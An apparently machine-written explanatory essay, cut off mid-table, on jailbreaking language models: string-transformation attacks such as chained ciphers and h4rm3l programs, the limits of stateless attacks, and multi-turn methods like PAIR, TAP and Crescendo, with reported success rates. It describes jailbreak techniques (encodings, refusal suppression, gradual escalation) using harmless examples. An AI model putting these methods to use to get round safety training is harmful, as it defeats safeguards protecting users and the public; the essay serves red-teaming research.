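# Jailbreaks that stateless string-transformation languages cannot express

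## Writing a jailbreak as a string function

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn from an enormous body of text. They then go through safety training, in which developers teach them to refuse requests for help with a crime, for example. A jailbreak keeps the harmful task but changes the wording around it, or the alphabet it is written in, until the model stops refusing. Researchers collect and invent jailbreaks to test models, which they call red teaming, and some of them now write jailbreaks as small programs. Such a program takes the harmful request as plain text and returns a disguised text, which the researcher sends to the model. Anyone can rerun the program, chain it to another, or have a computer search for a better one. Some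 attacks may not fit this form, however, and finding out which ones requires defining the form carefully.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave the definition that the later program-writing tools build on. An attacker starts with a prompt P that asks for forbidden behaviour and submits a modified prompt P′. The attack works if the model gives an on-topic answer to P. Here P is the request, and the target is the model under attack together with whatever its operator has built around it. *Jailbroken* assumes the attacker has black-box access, meaning they can chat with the model but cannot see its training data or its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The attacker also cannot change the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) or tamper with the record of earlier messages.

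### How a conversation becomes one text

A chat model produces each reply by continuing a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The application keeps a list of messages, each with a role: "system" for the operator's instructions, "user" for the person, and "assistant" for the model. Before every reply, a piece of code called a chat template joins the list into a single text and puts special marker tokens between the parts. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a documentation page for a software library that runs open models, shows this for two chat models descended from the same base model. One model's template encloses each user message between an opening and a closing mark, while the other's puts a role label in front of every message.

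In one example conversation, the user says hello, the assistant answers, and the user asks if they can ask a question. The template writes a marker that opens a user's turn, the greeting, and a marker that ends the message, and so on for the other two messages. It ends with a marker that opens an assistant's turn, with nothing after it. The text the model generates from there is the reply. Without that last marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

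The transcript is the ordered record of messages and replies, each marked with its author. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the model's input as one continuous stream containing the system's instructions, the user's messages, the earlier dialogue, any retrieved documents and the model's own reasoning. The role assigned to each piece of text is supposed to determine its authority. System instructions outrank the user's messages, and the model should treat text from a tool, such as a web page, as information rather than instructions.

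A black-box attacker writes the content of a user message, and the application adds the markers around it. The model's next reply depends on the entire stream, including its own earlier replies.

### Judges and success rates

A judge decides whether an attack worked. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) represents the judge as a function that takes the target's response and the original request and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. The judge can be a person, a crude program that looks for certain phrases, or another language model with grading instructions. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks that get a 1.

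Wei and colleagues labelled replies by hand. "Good Bot" means a refusal, "Bad Bot" means an on-topic answer to the forbidden request, and "Unclear" covers everything else, such as a reply from a model that could not make out the disguised text. Only "Bad Bot" replies count as successful jailbreaks. They did not assess whether the answers were accurate or useful, because they wanted to know whether the jailbreak had stopped the model from refusing.

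Measured jailbreak success rates depend heavily on the judge. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested seven models. With a rule-based judge, the overall success rate was 16.8% for one small Llama model and 40.8% for its successor. With a judge that assessed the content of the replies, the rates were 17.2% and 18.4%, so the apparent gap came from defects in the rule-based judge.

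The number of attempts also matters. Papers use "ASR" for both the success rate with one attempt per request and the rate when the best of many attempts counts, though these are different quantities. Chouldechova and colleagues liken such mismatches to a drug trial that compares two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another.

### Why researchers began chaining attacks

Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why safety training fails. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can set these aims against each other, for instance by demanding that the answer open with a cheerful phrase after which a refusal would be very odd. The second is mismatched generalisation. General training is much broader than safety training, so a model learns many skills that safety training doesn't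 cover, such as reading Base64 (a standard way of writing data as letters and digits). It can then follow an encoded request that it would treat with caution in plain text.

They tested 30 methods on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests from the companies' own red-teaming. The table gives the share of "Bad Bot" replies for some of the simple attacks and the combinations made from them.

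| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Request left as it is | 3% | 0% |
| Demand for a set opening phrase | 22% | 0% |
| Ban on the usual words of refusal | 25% | 16% |
| Base64 encoding | 34% | 38% |
| Those three attacks together | 56% | 66% |
| The same, with limits on style | 69% | 84% |
| The same again, with a website format and further constraints | 94% | 81% |

On a separate set of 317 requests, which Wei and colleagues did not look at until they had collected the data, the longest combination still succeeded 93% of the time on GPT-4 and 87% on Claude. The last increase in complexity did not help the attack on Claude, where success fell from 84% to 81%, a difference of one request out of 32. Combinations also fail when the target model cannot read them. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo could not follow Base64, so the combined attacks did not work on it.

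A disguise used alone can be weak. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), Base64, a simple letter-substitution cipher and the removal of all vowels succeeded an average of 1.3% of the time on five small open models. Some of these attacks may have failed because the models didn't understand the prompts, rather than because of good safety training. Researchers are still testing the hypothesis that attacks which fail alone can succeed together, including in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026).

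Let Σ be the alphabet and Σ* the set of all texts that can be written with it. A string function f: Σ* → Σ* takes one text as input and returns one text. String functions can be chained mechanically because the output of one is a valid input to the next, so if f and g are string functions, g(f(x)) is also a string function. A string-transformation language provides a set of ready-made string functions, called primitives, and a way to chain them. Its programs are stateless, meaning they keep nothing from earlier exchanges. Their output depends only on the input text and, where the language allows it, on chance.

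### String compositions

*Plentiful Jailbreaks with String Compositions* (Huang, 2024), one of the two clearest examples, collects 20 transformations. They include old ciphers, such as shifting every letter three places down the alphabet, and standard encodings, such as Base64, binary and Morse code. Others are closer to word games, such as tripling every vowel, stuttering the first syllable of each word, or swapping the opening sounds of neighbouring words. Three more put the text inside a snippet of Python, a JSON record (a common data format) or a LaTeX document.

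Huang requires every transformation f to have an inverse f⁻¹ such that f⁻¹(f(s)) = s for any text s, ignoring differences in capitalization. A chain of transformations therefore also has an inverse, which undoes the steps in reverse order.

A harmless sentence shows how this works. Let f₁ be the transformation Huang calls prefix rotation, which moves the first three letters of each word to the end and leaves words of three letters or fewer unchanged. Let f₂ spell each word backwards.

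- The request is "water the basil today".
- After f₁ it reads "erwat the ilbas aytod".
- After f₂ it reads "tawre eht sabli dotya".

Spelling each word backwards again and then moving the last three letters of each longer word to the front recovers the sentence. The order matters, because applying f₂ before f₁ turns the original sentence into "awret eht ablis otyad", and applying the two inverses in the wrong order produces nonsense.

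An attack in this scheme can encode the request, tell the target to encode its reply, or do both with different encodings. Since every step has an inverse, a program can automatically decode the reply into plain English and pass it on. This guarantee is weakest for the three document formats. A model asked for JSON, for example, may use its own field names and nesting, so Huang wrote the inverses for these formats to tolerate variation.

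The message to the target combines the scrambled text with a template that explains the encoding, using an innocuous sample sentence, and gives a few harmless questions and answers in the required form. A program can generate all of this from the request and the chosen chain, so the whole attack is still a string function.

Huang tested the method on 320 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful tasks, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Many of the 20 transformations did poorly alone, but the share of requests broken by at least one of them was much higher on every model, which suggests that they exploit different weaknesses. Huang then tried 25 randomly sampled chains on each request and counted a success if at least one got a harmful reply. The success rates were 83.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 87.5% for Claude 3 Haiku, 91.2% for Claude 3 Opus, and 88.1% for both GPT-4o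 and GPT-4o-mini.

A single random chain had a low success rate, but that is consistent with 88% success over 25 draws. If every request were equally easy and every draw independent, a chance of about 8% per draw would be enough. Real requests vary in difficulty, so the average chance per draw must have been somewhat higher. Repetition magnifies the judge's mistakes in the same way. A judge that wrongly marked 2% of harmless replies as successes would, over 25 such replies per request, count about 40% of requests as broken. The figures support the claim that a patient attacker drawing chains at random could get past these models on most requests, but they are much weaker evidence about any particular chain.

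Huang calls the procedure adaptive, and Wei and colleagues used the same term for counting a request as broken if any of 28 attacks succeeded. Neither procedure uses the target's replies to change the text of later attempts.

### h4rm3l

In *H4RM3L*, Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues (2024) present h4rm3l, which is much more permissive. It is a domain-specific language, a small programming language for one kind of job, embedded in the general-purpose language Python. The project's web page, *h4rm3l*, gives the general form of a program as D₁(θ₁).then(D₂(θ₂)) and so on, where each D is a primitive, each θ holds its settings, and "then" passes the text to the next primitive. One primitive inserts random strings of digits and letters every few words; its settings are the spacing and a seed, a number that makes the random choices repeatable. Another deletes each character with a given probability.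 Huang's rule would exclude that primitive, because nothing can restore a deleted letter with certainty. Doumbouya and colleagues have no such rule, so the target has to guess the missing letters.

The published set has around thirty specialised primitives. Some encode or scramble the request, while others wrap it in fixed wording, for example by asking for the answer in the style of an encyclopedia article or in the voice of a fictional character. A third group uses a second language model, called a helper model, to help prepare the message. The helper may translate the request into a language that appears little in safety training, such as Zulu, replace its words with rarer synonyms, or rewrite it as a persuasive appeal.

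The language also has two generic primitives. RoleplayingDecorator puts any chosen text before and after the request, which covers every attack that consists of a fixed template. TransformFxDecorator takes the source code of a Python function, written by the attacker, that can perform any computation on the text. The function receives the prompt, access to the helper model and a source of random numbers, and it returns the new prompt. Attackers can therefore use the language to express tricks that nobody had thought of when it was designed.

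Doumbouya and colleagues define the success rate of a program p as

ASR(p) = E[H(x, LM(p(x)))]

where E is the average over requests x drawn from some collection of harmful requests. The formula reads from the inside out. The program turns x into the disguised text p(x). The target LM gets that text and produces a response. The judge H compares the response with the original x and returns 1 if the behaviour is harmful and 0 if it is not. Each request passes through the program once and brings one call to the target and one verdict.

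Because a formula can score every program, a computer can search for programs with high scores. In each round, a language model receives 15 example programs and proposes 20 new ones. Each valid proposal is scored on five requests drawn at random from AdvBench, a public set of harmful prompts. Proposals that score above the pool's average join the pool as possible examples for later rounds.

The remaining decision is which examples to show the model. Doumbouya and colleagues treat this as a bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces slot machines with unknown odds and must choose between playing the one that has paid best so far and trying the others. They compared three ways of making this choice.

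- **Random choice** picks examples uniformly from the pool.
- **Reward by own score** gives an example with success rate s, in round t, a priority drawn from the distribution Beta(λts, λt(1−s)). The mean of that distribution is s and its variance is s(1−s)/(λt+1). Early draws therefore scatter widely and give weak programs a chance, while later ones settle on the strong. The constant λ sets how quickly this happens.
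- **Reward by offspring** ignores an example's own score and uses the scores of the proposals that followed when the model saw it. The priority starts out uniform and shifts towards examples with successful descendants.

Rewarding a program's own score worked fastest against GPT-4o, where the 20 best programs averaged over 80% by the tenth round. The same method took more than 60 rounds to reach that level on Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama-3-8B. Luck also played some part, since the run with random choice produced the single best program against GPT-4o.

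The searches produced 15,891 new attacks, of which 2,656, about one in six, had an estimated ASR of at least 40%. With five requests per program, 40% means two successes. A program with a true rate of 20% would succeed at least twice about a quarter of the time, so the 2,656 must include a fair number of programs that reached 40% by chance. Doumbouya and colleagues chose the small sample for speed and acknowledge that it makes the estimates less accurate.

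Their benchmark results are firmer. They took the ten best programs for each of six models, added 22 earlier or handmade attacks, and tested them all on 50 requests. The highest success rates were 94% on GPT-4o, 90% on Llama-3-70B, 88% on GPT-3.5, 82% on Claude 3 Haiku, 74% on Llama-3-8B and 44% on Claude 3 Sonnet. The two Claude figures are not comparable with the rest, because Anthropic noticed the harmful output during the experiments and put extra filters on the account. Success on one model often did not predict success on another. One program reached 92% on GPT-4o but 66% on Llama-3-70B, 10% on GPT-3.5 and 0% on the other three.

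All these numbers come from an automated judge, GPT-4 with instructions based on the three labels of Wei and colleagues. The judge also received the attack program so it could decode replies in cipher. On 122 responses that people had also labelled, it agreed with the human consensus 78% of the time, compared with 93% for individual annotators. Of the replies it labelled harmful, 72% were harmful by that consensus. The benchmark results can't simply be scaled down by that fraction, because the sample came from a pool with equal numbers of each label, and a strong attack produces a very different mix. Still, differences of a few points between programs mean little. The labelling rule also favoured the attacker by counting a reply as harmful if it showed willingness to comply, even if it contained no usable content.

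Across 10,460 of the synthesised attacks, success generally rose with the number of primitives in the chain. This agrees with what Wei and colleagues found by hand. The search may have exaggerated the trend here, though, because it kept building on programs that had already done well.

Both tools' success rates were measured on models from 2024, which developers have since replaced several times. Jailbreaks written as string functions are still in use. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) draws on 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers attacking deployed safeguards, including entrants in Anthropic's bug bounty programme and specialists at the British and American AI safety institutes. All 28 are templates, with an encoding step where needed, and none needs a language model to construct it. Nineteen use ciphers. In the seven-model test of October 2026,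 obfuscation was among the most consistently effective families of attack and the only one to exceed 32% on Microsoft's Phi-4.

h4rm3l has a primitive that accepts any Python function, so it can carry out any transformation of text that a computer can perform. Black-box attackers reach the target only by sending it text. Doumbouya and colleagues compare h4rm3l with earlier tools and conclude that the language "includes all string transformations, and hence all blackbox attacks".

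## What it means for a language to be unable to express an attack

The word "hence" in that sentence stands for a short argument:

1. Every black-box attack is a modification of a prompt, that is, a rule that turns one text into another.
2. h4rm3l contains every such modification.
3. So h4rm3l contains every black-box attack.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Doumbouya and colleagues base the claim that h4rm3l contains every modification on TransformFxDecorator, the primitive that runs any Python function on the request. They write that this primitive alone would make the language complete. Taken literally, that is a little too strong, because there are more functions from texts to texts than there are programs, so most of these functions have no program in any language. This exception doesn't matter here, since no attacker can use a function that no computer can compute.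 h4rm3l also has a few quirks, such as stripping null characters from the output and returning an empty text when a function crashes, but these don't matter much either.

The argument is weaker where it treats every black-box attack as a modification of a prompt. That idea comes from Wei and colleagues' definition, which Doumbouya and colleagues repeat and build on. But a definition only specifies how its authors use a term, and real attacks may not fit it.

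Doumbouya and colleagues use "black-box" in two senses. In a footnote, they explain it in terms of access, much as Wei and colleagues did. An attacker with that access can send a message, read the reply and write another. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe a black-box attack as a string transformation applied to a prompt. The opening premise is false in the first sense, because some attackers with only that access hold whole conversations. In the second sense it is true by definition, but the conclusion then covers only attacks of that form. Their formula for the success rate fits the second sense, because it does not allow for a second message.

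### Wrong type and missing information

An attack can be inexpressible in the language because it has the wrong type. A function's type describes what goes in and what comes out, and here the type is Σ* → Σ*, meaning one string in and one string out. An attack made of three messages has a list of strings as its output. An attack planted in a web page for an AI agent to read is a single string, but it reaches the target as a document rather than as the user's message.

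This mismatch is shallow in one respect, because a program can write three messages into one long text with separators between them. But h4rm3l has no instruction for splitting the text, sending the first part, waiting for the reply and sending the next part, so something else has to do that. If the whole text were sent unsplit, the target would receive one user message with three paragraphs and none of its own replies between them.

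An attack can also need information that does not exist until the assistant replies. Suppose someone asks an assistant to water the basil today, and the assistant declines and gives a reason. The next message answers that reason. A function written in advance could rebut the five most likely objections at once, but the message would be longer and odder, and it would miss any other objection.

These two problems can occur separately. An attacker who writes three messages in advance and sends them regardless of the replies doesn't need the missing information, but the attack still has the wrong type. Another attacker might spend an hour in test conversations, then open a new one and send a single message. That message looks just like the output of a string function, but the attacker used the target's earlier replies to arrive at it.

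### Primitives that query the target

Because h4rm3l runs arbitrary Python, a primitive could open its own connection to the target, hold a conversation there and use the replies to write its final text. From the outside, the program would still take one text and return one text. Doumbouya and colleagues leave this possibility open, since they say a transformation can execute any code and call auxiliary systems, including language models.

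None of the attacks they describe works this way. They started their search from 22 example attacks, three of which are described as calling a language model. Those three use the helper model to translate or reword the request, without using the target's replies.

Three more of the examples are borderline. Each appends a string that looks like gibberish to the request. Other researchers had found these strings through an automated search that used feedback from small open models, but the search was over before anyone wrote the primitive, which only appends the result.

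Adding a primitive that queries the target would let the language express many more attacks, but its programs would no longer be stateless. Their output would depend on the target's answers as well as on the request and chance, so the same program could produce different text when run against a different model. The same would be true if a user chose the target as the helper model.

Success rates would also become harder to compare, because the formula counts one call per request, while a primitive with a loop inside could make a hundred calls before returning. The conversation inside the primitive is separate from the one being evaluated, since the researcher sends the program's output as the first message of a new transcript, without the earlier replies. The language therefore still could not express an attack that depends on the target having already committed itself to something in the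 same conversation.

### Expressible but hard to find

Some attacks can be expressed in the language, but nobody finds the program that produces them. Similarly, nearly all general-purpose programming languages can compute the same functions, yet people still argue that some are more expressive than others. Felleisen's *On the Expressive Power of Programming Languages* (1991) tries to define this difference precisely. Felleisen looks at how much of a program has to change when the programmer can no longer use one construct. He considers it useless to compare the sets of functions that languages can compute, because the languages are usually universal, meaning they can compute anything a computer can.

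Take two languages that differ only in that the larger has an extra construct. The smaller language can express the construct if there is a mechanical translation from the larger to the smaller that meets three conditions:

- It turns every valid program into a valid program.
- It leaves the constructs that both languages share in place.
- It preserves behaviour, which Felleisen measures by whether the program eventually stops.

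A stricter version, macro-expressibility, adds that the construct must translate into one fixed template filled with its translated parts. For example, a language with "while" but without "repeat" can replace "repeat s until e" with "s; while not e do s". This works for any s and e, and the rest of the program stays the same. Programmers call such constructs syntactic sugar. A construct adds expressive power when removing it forces a programmer to reorganise the whole program. Felleisen proves that even universal languages can differ in expressive power. For example, a language whose functions evaluate their arguments only when needed cannot express functions that evaluate their arguments first.

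By this test, h4rm3l's specialised primitives are syntactic sugar. A user can replace the Base64 primitive in a program with TransformFxDecorator and a few lines of Python that do the encoding, without changing the rest of the chain. Doumbouya and colleagues show the same attack, a combination much like those Wei and colleagues tested, written in seven lines with specialised primitives and in about forty with generic ones.

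The search for new attacks nevertheless went much worse without the specialised primitives. Doumbouya and colleagues tested this with an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a system to see what it contributes. They ran the search against GPT-4o with only the two generic primitives, starting from the same attacks rewritten in that form. With the full set of primitives, the 20 best programs averaged over 80% by the tenth round, but with only the generic ones, the average was still below 70% after 80 rounds.

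The real gap is probably wider, because the search used small samples, on which weak programs can score well by chance. Doumbouya and colleagues retested the ten best programs from each search on a larger sample. Those from the full set averaged 80% on GPT-4o, while most of those from the generic set scored between 16% and 42%.

The reason is harder to establish because the comparison involves one model and the ablation changes several things at once. Examples in generic form are much longer, and the language model that proposes new programs has to write working Python inside a quoted string. Doumbouya and colleagues also suspect that a neutral name such as "AffixDecorator" could have made the search worse, because "RoleplayingDecorator" gives the model a clue about what the added text is for, but they report no test of this. The search did produce attacks beyond its starting examples, using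 Morse code, Pig Latin and a 13-place letter shift, probably because the examples already included other encodings such as Base64.

A primitive can add no expressive power to a language by Felleisen's strict test and still greatly change what a search finds in a day. Someone who complains that a string-transformation language cannot express some attack may mean only that a search is unlikely to find it with the existing primitives, and a new primitive would solve that problem. Persuasion is a plausible example, since rewriting a request persuasively is hard with ordinary string operations but easy to hand to a helper model.

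Felleisen's theory has more to offer on attacks that need missing information. Call two pieces of program interchangeable if swapping one for the other never changes how a program behaves. Felleisen proves that if a new construct stops two pieces from being interchangeable, the old language cannot macro-express that construct. (The converse fails, so a construct can be inexpressible without any such sign.)

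If every step is a deterministic string function, a program that runs any step once and writes the result twice produces the same text as one that runs that step twice and writes both results. With a step that sends its input to the target and returns the reply, the two programs can produce different text, because the target may answer differently the second time. No fixed template made of deterministic string functions can therefore replace that step.

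### Why one request is too easy a test

Suppose at least one text t gets the harmful answer for a given request and target. The function f(x) = t, which returns t for every input, is a string function and takes a couple of lines of Python in h4rm3l. So for a single request, the language can express a successful attack if and only if a successful text exists.

There are theoretical reasons to expect that one often does. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that such texts exist under certain assumptions. They give every sentence a score for some behaviour, from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good. A model's behaviour after a prompt is the average score of the sentence it writes next. They then treat the model's probability distribution over texts, P, as a mixture of a badly behaved part P₋ and a well-behaved part P₊:

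P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

The main theorem needs three assumptions.

- The weight α is greater than zero, so training has made the bad behaviour rare without removing it.
- The bad part stays bad after any prompt, with an average score no higher than some negative number γ.
- The two parts stay distinguishable. In a text drawn from P₋, each new sentence is on average more probable under P₋ than under P₊, by more than β on a logarithmic scale, however long the text already is.

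A prompt changes the balance between the two parts. The model's next sentence comes mostly from whichever part was more likely to produce the text so far. A typical sentence from P₋ multiplies the odds in favour of the bad part by roughly e^β, so enough of them will outweigh any α, however small. Wolf and colleagues prove that for every ε > 0 there is a prompt that brings the average score below γ + ε, and that a prompt of about this many sentences is enough:

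(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

Because α appears only inside a logarithm, making the bad behaviour rare gives little protection. With α = e⁻²⁰ (about two in a billion), β = 10 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 2.4, so three sentences are enough. Making the behaviour a thousand times rarer would add only 0.7 of a sentence. These values of α and β lie within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models.

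These assumptions are hard to check on a real model because nobody can separate it into the two parts. As a stand-in, Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to show a bad behaviour, had the copy write text, and gave that text to the original model as a prompt. The original began to behave badly after a few sentences, roughly as the theory predicts. But the behaviours they tested were disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, which differ from giving detailed help with a crime. The theorem also covers only the next sentence, whereas the judge of a jailbreak looks at the whole reply.

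The proof is also limited to the model, while the target may include filters that its operator has built around the model. A filter could stop a text that would have worked on the model alone. Wolf and colleagues do analyse one simple safeguard, in which the operator draws n replies and shows only the best-behaved one. This adds only (log n)/β sentences to the prompt.

The result also extends to conversations, under stronger assumptions. When a user spreads the text over several turns, the model's early refusals become part of its input and strengthen its well-behaved part. The proof then guarantees success only if the user adds extra text, roughly in proportion to the length of the model's replies. These lengths are upper limits on what an attacker needs, so the result does not show that conversations are harder to attack. The guarantee reaches the same level of bad behaviour in both settings,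 and it gives no reason to think that a conversation can produce behaviour that no single text could.

Considering many requests instead of one does not by itself solve the problem of triviality. For a benchmark of 50 requests, a program can store a table with a working text for each request that has one, and no attack that sends one text per request can beat it. Even with an endless supply of requests and a single target, there is a string function that returns the shortest working text for each request that has one. With the model's weights and unlimited time, a computer could search for these texts by trying candidates in order of length. But someone has to find the texts before the function is useful, and they will probably do so by trying candidates on the target and reading the replies.

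It is more useful to ask how well one program does when its author must finish it before knowing the requests and targets. For a given request, a string function must produce the same text for every target, or draw from the same distribution of texts if it is randomized. This is a handicap because many h4rm3l programs transferred poorly between models. In the retest, one of the more widely effective programs had an average success rate of 52% across the six models, ranging from 76% on GPT-3.5 to 2% on Claude 3 Sonnet.

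Someone who knew which of the six models they were attacking could have picked the best program for each and averaged 79%. That figure is somewhat inflated, because it takes the highest score among dozens of programs, and the two Claude models had the extra filters mentioned earlier. Even so, knowing the target clearly helps. A string function cannot find out which model it is attacking, while an attacker in a conversation may be able to tell from the first reply.

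## Attacks that depend on the target's replies

An attacker who reads the target's first reply before writing a second message is no longer applying a string function. The rule such an attacker follows is an attack policy. It takes the request and the transcript so far and returns the next message:

mₜ₊₁ = π(x, hₜ)

Here x is the request, hₜ is the transcript after t exchanges and π is the policy. The target replies with rₜ₊₁, and the attacker adds the new message and reply to the transcript and applies the policy again. The starting transcript h₀ is usually empty, though it may contain a greeting. A policy can also be randomized, assigning a probability to each possible next message.

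A string function is a policy that sends one message and ignores the transcript. A fixed sequence is a policy that uses the transcript only to count the messages already sent. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 45 multi-turn jailbreak methods, uses a longer formula that includes a strategy the attacker revises at each turn and a memory shared between parallel conversations. The shorter formula is enough for a single conversation, because the strategy itself depends only on the request, the transcript and chance.

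The success rate needs a new formula too, since the old one allowed for a single reply. For conversations of at most N messages it becomes

ASR(π, N) = E[max H(x, rₜ) for t = 1, …, N]

The judge H still returns 1 or 0, so the maximum is 1 if at least one reply succeeded. E now averages over the requests and any randomness in the policy and the target. The definition in *SoK* also lets the judge assess material combined from several replies. An attack that gets its result in pieces would otherwise be scored as a failure, because the judge would look at each reply alone.

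As with repeated draws, each extra reply gives the judge another chance to mistake a harmless reply for a harmful one. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, recommends that researchers report the maximum number of turns, whether the attacker sees hidden signals from the safety system, whether each trial starts a new conversation, and whether one harmful reply is enough to count as a success. The survey does not compare published success rates for multi-turn attacks because studies differ so much on these points.

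### A target with a random code

A policy can succeed where every string function fails, as this invented example shows. A gardening assistant opens each new conversation by stating a random code from 000 to 999. It waters the basil only if the user's next message contains that code and no other. Anyone who gets it wrong has to start a new conversation, which brings a new code.

The policy "copy the code from the greeting" always succeeds. A string function receives only the request, "water the basil today", so its output is independent of the code. Let p(c) be the probability that its output contains the code c and no other. These probabilities add up to at most 1, and each code comes up one time in 1,000, so the chance of success is

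(1/1000) × (p(000) + p(001) + … + p(999)) ≤ 1/1000

The best string function therefore succeeds 0.1% of the time. Over 25 fresh conversations, the number of draws Huang allowed per request, it succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.999²⁵, or about 2.5%, no matter how it spreads its guesses.

Without the words "and no other", a string function could succeed by listing all 1,000 codes in one message. This is the same trick as rebutting every likely objection at once, and it works on any target that accepts a long, odd message.

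Writing several messages in advance doesn't help either, since only the first one counts. A h4rm3l primitive that opens its own connection to the target also doesn't help, because that conversation would have a different code. With a million codes instead of a thousand, the string function's chance of success would fall to one in a million, while the policy would still always succeed. So the gap has no limit in principle, but the toy example doesn't show how large it is for real chatbots.

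### Working out a policy in advance

The string function fails in the toy because nobody can predict the code. Suppose instead that a target always gives the same reply to the same transcript, and that the attacker has a copy to practise on. The attacker can then work out the whole conversation beforehand:

1. Apply the policy to the request and the empty transcript to get the first message.
2. Send it to the copy and record the reply.
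3. Apply the policy to the longer transcript to get the second message, and continue in this way to the end.

The attacker can now send the recorded messages to the real target without reading the replies. Each message follows the same transcript as before, so it gets the same reply. If the policy is random, the attacker can try every outcome of its random choices and keep the best, which does at least as well as the average. So no policy can beat a well-chosen fixed sequence of messages against a known target that always gives the same reply to the same transcript.

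That sequence may be useless on any other target. If 1,000 gardening assistants each had their own permanent code, a string function written for assistant 417 would work on it every time but fail on the other 999. An attacker who copied the code from each assistant's greeting would succeed on all of them.

Theorists who study online algorithms make the same distinction. An online algorithm handles requests one at a time without knowing what comes next, and theorists study its worst case by imagining an adversary who picks the requests. An oblivious adversary writes the full list before the algorithm starts, while an adaptive adversary picks each request after seeing the algorithm's earlier decisions.

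A standard example is a computer whose fast memory holds ten pages of data while its programs use eleven. Whenever a program needs the missing page, the computer must throw out another to make room. An adaptive adversary always requests the page the computer has just thrown out, so every request is for a missing page. An oblivious adversary can do the same to a deterministic algorithm by predicting its decisions, but it can't tell which page is missing if the algorithm throws pages out at random.

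In a jailbreak, the target takes the place of the algorithm, a fixed sequence corresponds to the oblivious adversary, and a policy corresponds to the adaptive one. The comparison is imperfect because the theory usually assumes both adversaries know the whole algorithm, so the oblivious one lacks only the results of the algorithm's random choices. A black-box attacker starts out knowing much less about the target, so replies can help even against a deterministic chatbot.

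### Searches that end in one prompt

Some well-known attacks rely heavily on the target's replies, but only while searching for a prompt. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), in which an attacker language model writes a candidate prompt, the target replies, and a judge marks the reply as a success or a failure. After a failure, the attacker model receives the prompt, the reply and the verdict, and writes a new candidate.

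The attacker model keeps the full history of these attempts, but the target receives each candidate as the first message of a new conversation. When a candidate succeeds, PAIR returns only that prompt. A stateless language cannot express the search, but it can express the resulting prompt, because a string function can return any given text.

Chao and colleagues ran 30 PAIR searches in parallel for each of 100 requests, with up to three candidates per search. PAIR found a working prompt for 88% of the requests on Vicuna, an open model, 73% on Gemini Pro, 51% on GPT-3.5 and 48% on GPT-4, but only 4% on Llama 2 and 3% and 0% on two early Claude models. In these tests, the targets chose the most probable token at every step, which makes replies nearly repeatable, so a prompt that worked once should usually work again.

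Of the finished prompts that worked on GPT-4, 71% also worked on Vicuna, 65% on GPT-3.5 and 44% on Gemini Pro, but at most 2% worked on Llama 2 or either Claude model.

Replies seem to contribute less to PAIR than its design suggests. In a separate test with longer searches against Vicuna, PAIR was most likely to succeed on the first or second candidate, with diminishing returns after that. The attacker model writes the first candidate before seeing any reply, so a h4rm3l program with a helper model could write that candidate too. In searches of more than 50 rounds, performance dropped because the attacker model got stuck repeating itself.

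*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports a more direct comparison. An attacker model had ten turns to jailbreak the target and could see how its earlier attempts had gone. The baseline was to repeat the first turn independently. If M of N first attempts at a request succeed, then T independent repeats should succeed at least once with probability

1 − (1 − M/N)ᵀ

If 4 of 20 first attempts at a request succeed, at least one of ten repeats should succeed about 89% of the time. A high success rate after ten adaptive turns is therefore not, by itself, evidence that adapting helped. In initial experiments, the adaptive turns did no better than these repeats. Those experiments used only one attacker model with one set of instructions, and a better attacker might learn more from its failures.

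One possible reason is that the feedback in such loops carries little information. The loop stops at the first success, so the attacker model only receives verdicts of failure, as *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) notes about its own version of PAIR. Any more useful feedback has to come from the wording of the target's reply.

*Tree of Attacks* (2023) introduced TAP, which extends PAIR with branching and pruning. In each round, the attacker model writes several variations of each surviving prompt. A second model, the evaluator, discards variations that have drifted off topic before they reach the target. The target replies to the rest, the evaluator scores the replies, and TAP keeps only the prompts that scored best. PAIR is the special case with one variation per prompt and no pruning.

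The scores give TAP's attacker model more information than a plain failure does. According to *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026), they run from 0 to 10, where 10 means a successful attack, and the attacker model receives the score and history of the prompt it is revising. In *Tree of Attacks*'s tests, branching raised the success rate and pruning reduced the number of queries. The result is again a single prompt that anyone can reuse.

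This depends on the target seeing each candidate in a new conversation. The layered-defence paper's version of PAIR runs as a single conversation of up to ten turns. A message that succeeds there may depend partly on the earlier turns, and it might fail if sent alone.

### Attacks that need the target's own words

*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes Crescendo as a conversation that opens with a harmless question about the topic and moves towards the request in small steps, each referring to what the target has just written. On a harmless topic, the user might ask which herbs grow well indoors, then ask for more about "the second one", which has no meaning until the target has written its list, and then ask for a leaflet based on that answer.

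To study why this works, Russinovich and colleagues tested three short messages on Llama 2 70B. Message A asked for a short history of English profanity, B for a short history of one swear word, and C for a paragraph "using it". They estimated success from the probability that the reply would begin with "Sure" rather than "I", which usually opened a refusal.

| Messages sent | Estimated success of the last one |
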